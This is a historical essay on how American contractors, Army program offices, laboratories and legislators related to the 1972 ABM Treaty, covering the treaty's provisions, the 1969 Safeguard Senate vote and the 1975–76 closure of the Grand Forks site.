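# Defense constituencies and the ABM Treaty, from the 1969 Safeguard vote to the 2002 withdrawal

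## What the ABM Treaty limited, and who had a stake in missile defense

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defense against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force that October. It ended on 13 June 2002, when the United States withdrew. Throughout those thirty years, some American companies, military offices, laboratories and members of Congress depended on missile defense for income, careers or votes. It is hard to settle whether they helped weaken the treaty or only stood to gain when others did, and the answer depends first on what the treaty prohibited.

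### How an ABM system works, and why it worried people

An ABM system is designed to destroy warheads in flight. In Safeguard, the system the United States was building when it signed the treaty, a very large radar would detect incoming objects at long range, and a second radar would track them and guide nuclear-armed interceptor missiles. The long-range Spartan interceptor was to strike warheads above the atmosphere, and the short-range Sprint was to hit any that got through after they entered it. An attacker could respond with decoys that look like warheads on radar, clouds of radar-reflecting chaff, attacks on the radars themselves, or simply more warheads.

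The last of these was the main worry. American strategy rested on what Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara called assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and estimated that delivering 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If all 2,200 were missile warheads and a Soviet defense stopped 80% of them, about 440 would arrive, which would still be enough. (Many were in fact bombs on aircraft, which an ABM system can't stop.) If the defense stopped 90%, only 220 would arrive, and the United States would need about 4,000 weapons on alert to deliver 400. McNamara also insisted on planning for the worst plausible case, so the Pentagon would have ordered the extra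 warheads long before anybody knew whether the defense worked.

He expected the Soviets to reason the same way. According to the summary of the speech in the University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967* (1967), he argued that a heavy American system would push Moscow to add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out. He then announced a light system, aimed at China, in the same speech. The United States had already done something similar in its fiscal 1967 budget, which sped up the Poseidon submarine missile partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet ABM system.

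The Soviet government was slower to accept the case for limiting defenses. When the United States proposed strict ABM limits in 1967, Moscow refused to discuss defenses without also discussing offensive weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. By 1972 both governments had signed the treaty and stated in its preamble that limits on defenses would help curb the offensive race. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made the same case to Congress that June, in a briefing quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The idea was never cleanly tested, because the companion agreement on offensive arms did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both arsenals kept growing.

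### What the treaty forbade

The treaty has sixteen articles, reproduced in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Most of it is meant to prevent either country from getting around Article I.

The central promise, in Article I, is that neither side would deploy ABM systems to defend its whole territory or provide "a base for such a defense". The second part of this promise is mostly about radars. The Department of State (1972), explaining the treaty to Nixon before he sent it to the Senate, gave the example of radars built for another purpose that could support a nationwide system. Large radars take years to build and satellites can see them, so a country that started building them would give its rival years of warning.

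Article II defines an ABM system by its function, which is to counter "strategic ballistic missiles or their elements" in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The word "currently" proved important. According to the Department of State, the three components were a list of what existed in 1972, while the definition covered anything that served the same function.

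Article III forbids all deployment and then makes two exceptions. Each country could have one site around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. Each site had to fit inside a circle of 150 kilometers' radius, and the two centers had to lie at least 1,300 kilometers apart, so that they couldn't merge into a regional defense. The Soviet Union then had about 1,618 ICBM launchers finished or under construction, by the Department of State's estimate, so two hundred interceptors were never going to blunt a full attack. Moscow kept the system it had already built around the capital. The Americans kept their site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had to abandon the one they had begun near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. (A 1974 Protocol cut the allowance to one site each.)

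In Article V, each side undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The ban starts before deployment because these systems could spread quickly. A country can move mobile launchers or build more of them with little site work, and interceptors in orbit would cover the whole country whether or not anyone intended it. The article also bans launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly, since either would make the limit of 100 meaningless.

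Article VI barred the parties from giving air-defense missiles or other non-ABM equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode". New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of each party's own territory and face outward. In April 1972 the American delegation gave its own examples of testing in an ABM mode, including firing an interceptor at a target that flies like a strategic missile. The two governments later agreed on a definition, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces. They did not draw a precise line between ABM systems and defenses against shorter-range missiles (theater missile defense), which the treaty did not limit as such. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* traces the negotiations of the 1990s to that gap.

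The negotiators also considered future technologies, such as lasers, that might one day do the work of interceptors. In Agreed Statement D, a side document that both heads of delegation initialed on the day of signing, the two sides agreed on what to do if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, with components that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. They would discuss specific limits on those systems and adopt the limits by amendment (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). The Department of State took this to mean that neither side could deploy such a system in the meantime, even at a permitted site. Statement D does not mention development or testing, and from 1985 American officials and senators fought over whether Article V's ban on developing and testing space-based and other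 mobile systems covered the new technologies (the narrow interpretation) or did not (the broad one).

### Upkeep and exit

Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint American-Soviet body where each side could raise suspicions about the other, provide information voluntarily, and work out amendments or agreed interpretations. The commission had no power to issue rulings, but it did produce agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* reported two new ones from its spring 1985 session, when relations between the two countries were poor. Article XIV required a joint review every five years. At the first, in 1977, both governments found that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

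Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The party had to name the events but did not have to persuade anyone, and the article requires no vote in any legislature. On 9 May 1972, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated in advance that failure to reach fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be a basis for withdrawal. Five years passed without those limits, but the United States stayed in. Withdrawal required someone who wanted it, as well as a legal right and a stated ground.

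### What stayed legal

The treaty's sixteen articles never mention research. The limits in Article V begin at development, which the American negotiators took to start when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, though the two sides never wrote down a formal definition. Verification was the obstacle to limiting research, since each country relied on satellites and other remote means to check on the other, and a satellite can't see into a laboratory.

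The treaty left even more room for fixed, land-based systems. Article IV let each side develop and test them at agreed ranges, with up to fifteen launchers. The American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which urged the Reagan administration to adopt the broad interpretation, accepted that the restrictive interpretation allowed research on every type of technology and field tests of fixed land-based components using technology newer than 1972. Article VII also let both countries modernize their existing systems within the treaty's other limits.

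The treaty also did not cap spending. It ruled out building hundreds of interceptors, but a company that wanted research contracts could easily accept it. So not everyone who earned a living from missile defense had a reason to want the treaty gone.

### Who had a stake

In 1967 McNamara complained of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of new weapons, as Time's *Defense* reported. People push that development along, and some of them have a material reason to. A *program constituency* here means the people and organizations whose income, careers or votes depend on one government program continuing. The constituency for missile defense had four parts.

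- Contractors are the firms that design and build the system, from the prime contractor (which holds the main government contract) down through its subcontractors.
- Program offices are the parts of the government that manage the work. When the Johnson administration named its 1967 system Sentinel, it put an Army lieutenant general, Alfred Starbird, in charge, according to a statement held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Offices like his change their names more readily than they close.
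- Laboratories do the research, and some had been at it since the 1940s. Baucom (1989), in *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*, describes Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University at work on anti-aircraft missiles for the Army and Navy as the Second World War ended. (Bell was a company's laboratory, so the line between the first part and this one is blurry.)
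- Legislators belong when the program brings work to their own state or district, through a factory, a base or a missile site.

*Ideological advocates* are people and groups who back missile defense or oppose the treaty from conviction, whether or not they gain from contracts. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, is an example. Senators James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama also belong in this group, judging by their stated reasons. They cast the only votes against the treaty when the Senate approved it by 88 to 2 in August 1972. Lang (2017) reports in *SMDC History*, an Army history, that they called it "immoral" to give up an available means of defending the population.

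Principle and local interest are hard to separate in Allen's case. His stated reason was moral, but his state also had jobs at stake because the Army ran Safeguard from Huntsville, Alabama. In Montana, the treaty ended work on a site already under construction, yet neither of the state's senators voted against it. One lopsided vote on a popular president's treaty is weak evidence, but it does show that local work did not automatically produce opposition.

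### Telling influence from benefit

Defense firms made money from missile defense both while the treaty lasted and after it ended, so payments to them are poor evidence that they influenced its fate. To show that the program constituency eroded the treaty, one would want evidence that its members asked for something the treaty forbade, or for a looser reading of it, before the decision was made. One would also want memoranda, testimony or votes that connect the request to the people who decided. It is hardest to show that the decision would probably have gone the other way without the pressure. Close votes help with this, as do comparisons between legislators who shared a party and an outlook but differed in how much missile-defense work they had in their states or districts.

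If instead the president had already made up his mind, advocates without contracts were pushing just as hard, and the firms got involved mainly to bid on contracts, then the constituency profited from the treaty's erosion, but the erosion had other causes. Campaign contributions alone are not enough to establish the firms' influence, because firms give money to politicians who already agree with them.

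In an awkward intermediate case, a constituency might never argue against the treaty but still keep a program funded through lean years, so that a later president has an existing program to expand. That should count as influence only if the program would otherwise have ended and the later decision depended on the program's existence. Such influence would also be easy to miss because, as Baucom observed, ABM work drew little public attention while it was only research and became a national controversy when deployment was in prospect.

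Baucom also found several causes behind the 1983 decision to expand the program, including new technology, strategic doctrine, arms control and national politics. He was the official historian of the office that ran the resulting program, a position unlikely to encourage close scrutiny of contractors. Still, anyone making a claim about the constituency's influence has to weigh it against those explanations.

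In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Nixon administration wanted an ABM site around Washington, which the new treaty allowed. Lang recounts that Congress and the public objected, the administration quietly dropped the idea, and the appropriations included no money for it.

The episodes to which this test applies run as follows.

- August 1969: the Senate approves the first phase of Safeguard by a single vote.
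- 1972–1983: the United States joins the treaty, closes its only ABM site in early 1976 and carries on with research.
- March 1983: President Ronald Reagan announces the research program that becomes the Strategic Defense Initiative.
- October 1985: the Reagan administration announces the broad interpretation, and the dispute over it runs until 1993.
- 1991–2000: Congress turns toward a national missile defense. In July 1995 a Senate committee approves a bill requiring one with several sites, which the *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate* judged would violate the treaty. American and Russian negotiators sign agreements on theater defenses on 26 September 1997, a date the Federation of American Scientists records.
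- 13 December 2001: President George W. Bush gives notice of withdrawal, which takes effect six months later.

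## The 1969 Senate vote to deploy Safeguard

On 6 August 1969, nearly three years before the ABM Treaty, the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard. With a margin that small, anything that changed one senator's vote could have decided the result, and defense contracts are an obvious candidate. By then, the Army had spent nine years asking for permission to build a missile defense.

### From Nike Zeus to Sentinel

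The program grew out of Nike, Bell Telephone Laboratories' anti-aircraft missile. Baucom describes the original proposal as a 1,000-pound missile that could reach about 60,000 feet. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010), a history based on the Nixon archives, reports that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Army won responsibility for ABM work over the Air Force's protests. The Army's first system, Nike Zeus, was a three-stage missile with a nuclear warhead, guided by radars and computers on the ground. From 1960 the Army pressed to deploy it. Representative Daniel Flood urged the government "to loose the Zeus", and Congress typically voted money for deployment that the administration left unspent.

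McNamara turned the Army down repeatedly, and in 1963 he started Nike-X instead. Nike-X introduced Spartan and Sprint, the two interceptors Safeguard later used. Spartan was a longer-range version of the Zeus missile and could reach warheads about 100 miles up. Sprint accelerated so fast that it could be launched after atmospheric drag had stripped away decoys and other light objects. The new radars steered their beams electronically rather than by turning an antenna, so they could follow many more targets at once.

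Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, held the prime contract for Safeguard, and Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, led the design. McDonnell Douglas built the Spartan interceptor and Martin Marietta built the Sprint. Raytheon made the missile site radar, which guided the interceptors, and General Electric made the larger radar that detected warheads at long range. ABM work was lucrative well before anyone approved a deployment. Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island, who supported Safeguard, told the Senate that the Kennedy administration had spent between $278 million and $287 million a year on it from 1961 to 1963.

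In 1965 the Army's program office and its prime contractor, Bell Laboratories, openly proposed producing and deploying a national system, mainly against future Chinese missiles. According to *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr 2000), a collection of declassified papers, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, the White House's group of outside scientists, recommended against deployment. McNamara accepted the panel's basic arguments and rejected the proposal.

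Besides fearing an arms race, McNamara thought the technology wasn't ready. Defense also looked more expensive than offense. A 1964 study by General Glenn Kent estimated that keeping 70% of Americans alive in a nuclear war would cost the United States at least two dollars for every dollar the Soviets spent on expanding their attack. For 90% survival, the ratio was six to one.

President Lyndon Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967. Spinardi attributes this largely to the coming election, since Republicans were preparing to accuse Johnson of allowing an "ABM gap". China's first hydrogen bomb test, in June, strengthened the case for deployment, as did Moscow's refusal to negotiate on defenses alone. Burr also mentions pressure from the Joint Chiefs and from hawks in Congress. The result was Sentinel, the light system that McNamara announced that September.

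### Why the sites moved to missile fields

The Army chose fifteen areas for Sentinel installations. Ten were major cities, one was in Alaska, and four were air force bases with retaliatory bombers or missiles. The city sites drew in people who had no settled view on nuclear strategy. Critics, including the Federation of American Scientists, warned that an attacker would target the ABM sites, making the nearby cities "megaton magnets". Residents also worried that the interceptors' nuclear warheads might explode by accident or too soon after launch. Congress had voted for years for ABM money that nobody spent, but it now had an organized coalition against deployment.

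On 6 February 1969, Nixon's new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel for a review. Kissinger later wrote that the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism." On 14 March Nixon announced its replacement, Safeguard, which would have up to twelve sites. The first phase consisted of two sites in sparsely populated areas of Montana and North Dakota, next to fields of Minuteman missiles (the main American ICBM).

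The move also had a technical rationale. A long-range interceptor defending cities has to pick out its target among decoys. At a missile field, Sprint can wait until the decoys are gone, and the defenders can ignore any warhead that is going to miss the silos. A few warheads getting through also matters less, since a silo field is useful as long as enough missiles survive to retaliate. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory had called this a much easier problem than defending the whole country.

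Safeguard used nearly the same interceptors and radars as an earlier system designed to stop a few crude Chinese missiles, but it was meant to protect silos from a Soviet attack. Each site depended on a single missile site radar, and the interceptors were useless if an attacker destroyed it or a high-altitude explosion blinded it. The Army had asked for two radars at each site and been refused.

The plan also drew support from people with different aims. On 5 March Kissinger told Nixon that one group of supporters wanted to protect the missile force and opposed any larger defense of cities, which they thought would start an expensive arms race. The other group saw the same sites as a first step toward a heavy defense of the population against the Soviet Union. Nixon liked to talk about protecting people, while Laird and the Pentagon cared much more about protecting Minuteman.

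### The campaign for votes

On 10 March, four days before the announcement, Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow gave him a forecast of the Senate vote. Harlow wrote that Johnson's system had no chance and that the modified plan would lose by 58 to 42. It could pass only with "maximum effort, including all-out Presidential participation."

Nixon took the advice and "alternately cajoled and berated" senators on both sides. He also criticized cabinet members, including Laird, for not doing enough, and told his staff to lobby only undecided senators they had a chance of winning over. His aide Patrick Buchanan proposed that the Pentagon release secret information about Soviet and Chinese forces at the right moment to embarrass Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent. General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, worried that such a campaign would be as "insidious" as the opponents' and less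 sophisticated.

The opponents' great advantage was their support among scientists. Congress had usually relied on the Pentagon and other government experts for advice about weapons, but outside scientists began to testify on 6 March 1969. The hearings recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic and foreign policy implications of ABM systems* (1969) opened that day and ran until 28 March. All the former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard, and so did several men who had run Pentagon research. Spinardi cites a survey by Anne Cahn, which found that 20 of the 32 scientists in her sample who testified to Congress were against and 12 were in favor. The White House looked for more scientists who were in favor. Kissinger sent Harlow a list of scientists "who probably favor the ABM" under the heading "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM".

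Most critics accepted Nixon's aim of keeping the American deterrent credible but disputed whether Safeguard would serve it. Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, endorsed that aim when he spoke for the Federation of American Scientists before a House subcommittee (*York Testifies on ABM*, 1969). Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine set out the opponents' case on 1 August in *Safeguard and National Priorities* (1969), arguing that the Soviets could cancel the added protection with a few months' production of offensive missiles. He also worried about how the Soviets would see Safeguard. The United States was developing missiles with several accurate warheads each, which could destroy Soviet silos. A defense too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, and Soviet planners, like McNamara, would have to prepare for the worst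 case.

Supporters argued that the country couldn't wait. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia pointed to the SS-9, a large Soviet missile that he thought could destroy American silos. Nobody knew what the Soviets intended to do with it, but a defense would take years to build, so work had to start at once to have one by 1975. Byrd admitted that he had doubts and said he had resolved them "in favor of defense." Senators who couldn't judge the radars for themselves faced roughly the same choice about how to resolve their doubts. Muskie thought the doubts favored waiting, because building Safeguard early could provoke the Soviets and commit the country to a poor design.

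### Three amendments in one day

Safeguard was a small part of a military bill worth more than $20 billion. Time reported that $759.1 million was at issue for the first steps in deployment, and the administration estimated that the whole system would cost $6 billion to $7 billion. Pastore said the two sides were only $345 million apart, presumably because the main opposition proposal would have left research money in place.

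That proposal came from John Sherman Cooper, a Republican from Kentucky, and Philip Hart, a Democrat from Michigan. Before the Senate voted on it, Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, offered a stricter substitute. Voteview's roll-call entry *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 53* describes her substitute as barring all money for Safeguard or any of its components, including research and testing.

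Safeguard's opponents tried to soften Smith's amendment (Congressional Record, 1969). Albert Gore of Tennessee suggested exempting research on radar and computer components of other weapons. Smith agreed, but by then the change needed unanimous consent, and Barry Goldwater objected. When J. William Fulbright asked again, John Stennis of Mississippi, who was managing the debate for Safeguard's supporters, also objected. The unmodified amendment lost 11 to 89, with Kennedy, Cooper and Hart voting against it.

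Smith then offered a revised version that protected research on any other ABM or weapons system but still cut off Safeguard. The Senate split 50 to 50, recorded as Voteview's *Vote 54*. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment, which explains the often-repeated figure of 51 to 50. Spinardi credits Agnew's vote with saving the program, but the amendment would have failed without it because a tie defeats an amendment in the Senate.

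The third vote was on Cooper-Hart itself, which would have allowed ABM research and development to continue but prohibited deployment and the acquisition or preparation of sites. It would also have kept the research away from the proposed ABM sites, closing a loophole that had let officials describe the first phase as essentially "R&D at an operational site". Cooper-Hart lost 49 to 51, according to Voteview's *Vote 55*. All one hundred senators voted both times, so at least one was willing to end Safeguard altogether but not to keep it as research.

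The second version of the amendment won 50 votes, up from 11 for the first. Its main change was to protect other research, though some senators may have opposed the first version only because it would have displaced Cooper-Hart. Muskie had already observed that senators broadly agreed on continuing development. Bell Laboratories and the Army's research offices therefore had much less to lose than the firms that would make the interceptors and radars, since they could have expected work to continue in some form even if the opponents had won.

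### What officials believed about the system

Nixon's advisers privately saw limits in Safeguard from the start. Kissinger told him in a memorandum of 5 March 1969, before any announcement, that the administration could claim the system was effective only against surprise attacks on bombers, accidental launches, early Chinese attacks and "very limited attacks on Minuteman." Six days later Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on his committee's view that Safeguard "can't really do the job". Nixon went ahead because he and Kissinger thought the limited purposes worthwhile and did not want to give up a weapon while the Soviets were building theirs.

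Doubts about Safeguard grew after the vote. At the end of 1969 the Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended expanding the system, while conceding that an attack with about 2,000 warheads would overwhelm even the planned four sites at missile fields, though the sites would still absorb 300 to 400 of the warheads. Kissinger told Nixon of an Army analysis in which the first two sites saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. He also warned that critics would accuse them of proceeding with a "virtually worthless system". The phrase came from Laurence Lynn, who analyzed the program on Kissinger's staff and had used it in a memorandum that January, though he favored further deployment.

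Much of the pessimism about Safeguard came from the Army. Lynn reported in January 1970 that the Army's ballistic missile defense agency was "vigorously poormouthing the Minuteman defense potential of Safeguard". The agency wanted a different system, with smaller and cheaper radars, that would defend silos properly. That gave it a reason to talk down its own program, so its pessimism should be discounted somewhat. But the science advisers had reached similar conclusions, partly from the Army's briefings, and the Pentagon conceded several of the same points in its review.

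In April 1970 officials of the prime contractor, Bell Laboratories, joined the critics. They told the White House that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but that its contribution to military missions would be "very slight". According to Burr, one of their criticisms was that the system could not tell warheads from balloon decoys. Safeguard could meet its specifications and still fail at its task because they described what each missile and radar had to do, and few people thought they reflected the conditions of a large nuclear attack. Kissinger said Bell had wanted for some time to leave the ABM business once the second phase was finished.

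Lynn had not expected this and saw "potential for disaster" in it. Nixon wrote on Kissinger's memorandum, "my guess is that the real reasons are their scientists and P.R. fears." He may have been partly right, because Bell was uncomfortable about public criticism of its defense work. But that discomfort would better explain why the company wanted to leave than why it raised technical objections, which government analysts shared.

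In public, the Pentagon continued to present expert advice as support for Safeguard. John Foster, its head of research, cited a committee led by Lawrence O'Neill. In a reply quoted in *Invoking the Experts* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, complained that Foster's remarks implied recommendations the members had not made.

Nixon's 1970 plan was to start construction at a third missile field, at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, and do preliminary work at five more sites. On 12 August Cooper moved to strike $322.2 million for additional sites and lost 47 to 52, according to Voteview's *Vote 483*. The administration had widened its margin from two votes to five within a year, although its confidence in the system had fallen. But Congress funded only the sites at missile fields, not those meant to defend the population. Kissinger recalled that Nixon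 accepted Whiteman because he was convinced nothing else would pass.

### Why the administration won

Nixon was sure he deserved the credit. The day after the 1969 votes, he sent his staff a memorandum telling them to publicize "the true story as to Presidential influence". By his account, the count before his television announcement had been 20 to 46, with the rest undecided, and his broadcast changed the outcome. He also wanted them to stress that he had never twisted arms. The memorandum is poor evidence on its own because it was a publicity order, and its numbers differ from Harlow's.

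Harlow's count is better evidence because he made it before the vote, when he had no victory to explain. Between 10 March and 6 August, Nixon's side gained eight or nine votes, which is what Harlow had thought possible with an all-out presidential effort. But in those five months Nixon also moved the sites away from the cities, and both sides published and testified at length. Harlow may also have given a gloomy estimate to get Nixon's attention. Even so, presidential pressure is the best-documented explanation, and it was aimed at the senators who decided the outcome.

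One of Nixon's arguments for Safeguard was that it would help in the coming arms talks with Moscow. Pastore said he had asked Nixon point blank whether it would interfere with disarmament, and Nixon answered, "It will strengthen my hand." Pastore added that the Soviets had announced within three days of the Senate's 1968 vote for Sentinel that they were ready to talk, though he called this an extraordinary coincidence. The Federation of American Scientists thought the logic was backward, because just before talks began the United States would be building what it wanted both sides to prohibit. Muskie doubted that a proud and powerful country would negotiate well under threat.

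It is less clear whether Nixon meant to trade Safeguard away. He said in his memoirs that he did, and in a memoir chapter in the name of Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, Nixon tells Wiesner that he needed a "bargaining chip with the Russians". But Nixon was writing after the event, and Wiesner's son wrote the chapter in his father's voice. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ABM ban was probably not in the American interest. Nixon also kept pushing for population defense, which made Safeguard harder to get through Congress. Spinardi found nothing conclusive in the archives and thinks Nixon wanted both the defense and the leverage.

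Senators' beliefs mattered more to the vote than Nixon's private intention. Pastore had supported an ABM system for years and didn't need the bargaining argument. Byrd's case is better evidence of its effect because he had doubts, and he cited the president's belief that Safeguard would strengthen his negotiating position as one reason for his vote. His other reasons included the Soviet threat and his trust in American engineering. The bargaining argument therefore probably helped Nixon's lobbying by giving a doubtful senator a reason to vote for a system that might not work. It also made a later treaty easier to accept, because a senator who had voted for Safeguard as something to trade had little basis for objecting when Nixon traded it.

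The evidence that defense contracts influenced the vote is thinner than one might expect. Senator Pastore called it "nonsense" that a supporter must be "a stooge or the captive of the industrial complex", and Senator Muskie complained of a private sector "preoccupied with hunting the next arms contract", but neither named a company.

White House officials helped a citizens' committee raise money for the ABM campaign. In April 1969 Haig reviewed three papers from another presidential aide, Alexander Butterfield, before their release, and one was a fund-raising letter for a "Committee for the ABM and a Strong America". This does not show who donated, though defense firms would have been natural donors to approach. A second group, the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy, recruited the young analysts Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, who supplied material to Senator Henry Jackson of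 Washington before the vote. That account comes from Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1969*, a wiki page that does not mention contractors' money. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had recommended both men. He also testified for Safeguard, and he pursued its scientific opponents over errors in their calculations so persistently that a professional society investigated. On this evidence, the second committee belongs with the ideological advocates.

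Spinardi reports no approach by a contractor to a senator. That isn't strong evidence that none happened, because he worked mainly from White House papers, and a company that wanted a senator's vote had no need to write to the president. Better evidence comes from the prime contractor, Bell Laboratories, which had asked for deployment in 1965 but in the months after the vote was warning the government about the system and planning to leave the business. The Army agency wanted a successor. The makers of the missiles and radars had the clearest interest in deployment, and they could have lobbied without Bell.

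Because the vote was tied, a link between a company and one undecided senator would be enough to reopen the question. Statistical studies of the roll calls have looked for such an effect by comparing senators with and without contracts in their states. The program constituency had asked for an ABM system throughout the 1960s and had kept the technology in development until a president wanted it, but the documented pressure on wavering senators in 1969 came from the White House.

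## The closing of Safeguard and the research that survived it, 1972–1983

In 1969 Nixon planned as many as twelve Safeguard sites. By July 1974 the United States had agreed to keep only one, and in February 1976 it shut that one down. It gave up most of the planned sites in arms talks with the Soviet Union, during which it changed its position several times.

### From twelve sites to one

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each country to a single ABM site around its capital. The offer was odd because the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow, while the United States was building at missile fields and had not started anything around Washington.

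In a memoir that Spinardi quotes, Kissinger called the offer a "first-class blunder" and blamed it on bargaining among the agencies. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency would have preferred no ABM systems at all, but they thought Moscow would accept a limit that matched what it had already built. The Pentagon feared a complete ban and backed the one-site limit because it would "at least keep ABM technology alive". This is the clearest sign in the negotiations of officials protecting the program, and they did so by supporting a very tight limit on deployment.

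The Soviets promptly accepted the first American offer, which left the Americans with an arrangement few of them wanted. In August 1970 the Americans also proposed a complete ban, without withdrawing the first offer. In March 1971 Nixon added a third proposal, under which the Soviets would keep their Moscow system and the United States would keep four sites at missile fields. Soviet negotiators called four sites to one "manifestly inequitable" and also rejected three to one. The treaty's two-site limit came from a Soviet proposal that Washington had at first rejected.

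Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, thought the 1969 fight had made Nixon more willing to trade, because Nixon learned from it that political support for deployment was unlikely to last. If Garthoff was right, Safeguard's opponents influenced the treaty despite losing the vote.

On 26 May 1972, the day the treaty was signed, Laird advised the Army to stop construction at Malmstrom, all future work at the other sites and any research the treaty would prohibit, according to *Seize the High Ground*, an official Army history (Walker, Bernstein and Lang, 2003). Malmstrom was only about 8% complete, after problems with funding, labor disputes and the weather. Work at Grand Forks continued. When the Senate consented to the treaty that August, Safeguard's supporters were therefore giving up sites where little had been built and keeping the one well under way.

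The 1974 Protocol, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July, cut each side's allowance to one site and 100 interceptors. The United States gave up little, because Congress had already refused to pay for a site around Washington. The Protocol did not enter into force until 24 May 1976, and by then the United States had closed its one permitted site.

### The votes to close Grand Forks

The Grand Forks site reached full operation on 28 September 1975, with 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors. On 2 October the House voted to close it. The House Appropriations Committee had concluded that the site would do too little good to justify its operating cost. The treaty limited it to 100 interceptors, while the Soviets were deploying missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. Baucom notes that opponents had made the same basic argument six years earlier.

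During the House proceedings it also came out that the Pentagon itself had been planning for two years to close the site on 1 July 1976. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had told Congress as early as February 1974 that Safeguard would run at full capacity for only a year. After the House vote he nevertheless asked Senator John McClellan of Arkansas, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, to keep it open. He argued that the Army would learn a good deal from operating such a complicated system, and that the site's long-range radar could give early warning of missiles coming over the Arctic. He also thought the United States should not give up its only ABM system without getting something from the Soviets in return.

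McClellan's committee agreed, reasoning that after spending almost $6 billion, the country might as well pay the small additional cost of running the system for a while. But on 14 November Edward Kennedy proposed closing the site, and the Senate narrowly rejected the proposal. Four days later he offered a compromise that would keep the long-range radar and close everything else, and it passed by 52 to 47.

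President Gerald Ford signed the law on 9 February 1976, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the shutdown the next day. The site had been fully operational for 136 days. According to Baucom, a third of the people in the nearby town of Langdon lost their jobs. The Air Force took over the radar, the only part of Safeguard that another service had a use for, and was still using it for missile warning and for tracking objects in orbit when the Army published its history in 2003.

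### Was there any momentum to stop?

Many people in 1969 and 1970 had expected the opposite. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that once a weapons project reaches the expensive stage of development, it "tends to build up a momentum of its own." Adam Yarmolinsky, a former Pentagon official who opposed the ABM system, warned that a production line would create powerful pressure to expand it. On this view, approving the first two sites would make it very hard to refuse the other ten.

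Spinardi concludes from Safeguard that the "military-industrial complex", the alliance of armed services and arms makers that critics blamed for the arms race, is far from all-powerful. He puts the system's cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. The work kept reasonably well to its budget and schedule, yet the government dropped Safeguard almost as soon as it was finished.

Part of his explanation is that the program's natural defenders weren't very committed to it. The Army had been losing interest in missile defense since the late 1960s, when it was preoccupied with Vietnam and conventional defense in Europe. By 1970 its own missile defense agency preferred a different design, and Bell Laboratories wanted no more ABM contracts.

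The rest of his explanation concerns lock-in, when past investment and commitments make a program very hard to stop. Economists usually explain lock-in by increasing returns. A technology that gets early investment improves, attracts more users and leaves its rivals behind. Large government projects benefit less from this because they often involve short production runs for a single customer. Spinardi borrows an alternative explanation from William Walker's study of nuclear reprocessing in Britain, where hard-to-break commercial contracts and other arrangements kept a project going. Safeguard had no comparable arrangements, and the strongest commitment in force, the ABM Treaty, worked against expansion.

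The closure is a weaker test than Spinardi's conclusion suggests, because most of the constituency had little left to gain from the site. The Army had finished construction and installed the equipment by October 1974, so by the time of the vote the builders had done most of the work Grand Forks would bring them. The Pentagon had also dissolved, in 1974, the command that the Army had chosen to operate Safeguard. Major General Robert Marshall, who ran the Army's missile defense program, complained in March 1976 that losing the planned year of operation had hurt the program, but the dispute was mainly over whether to close the site in February or July.

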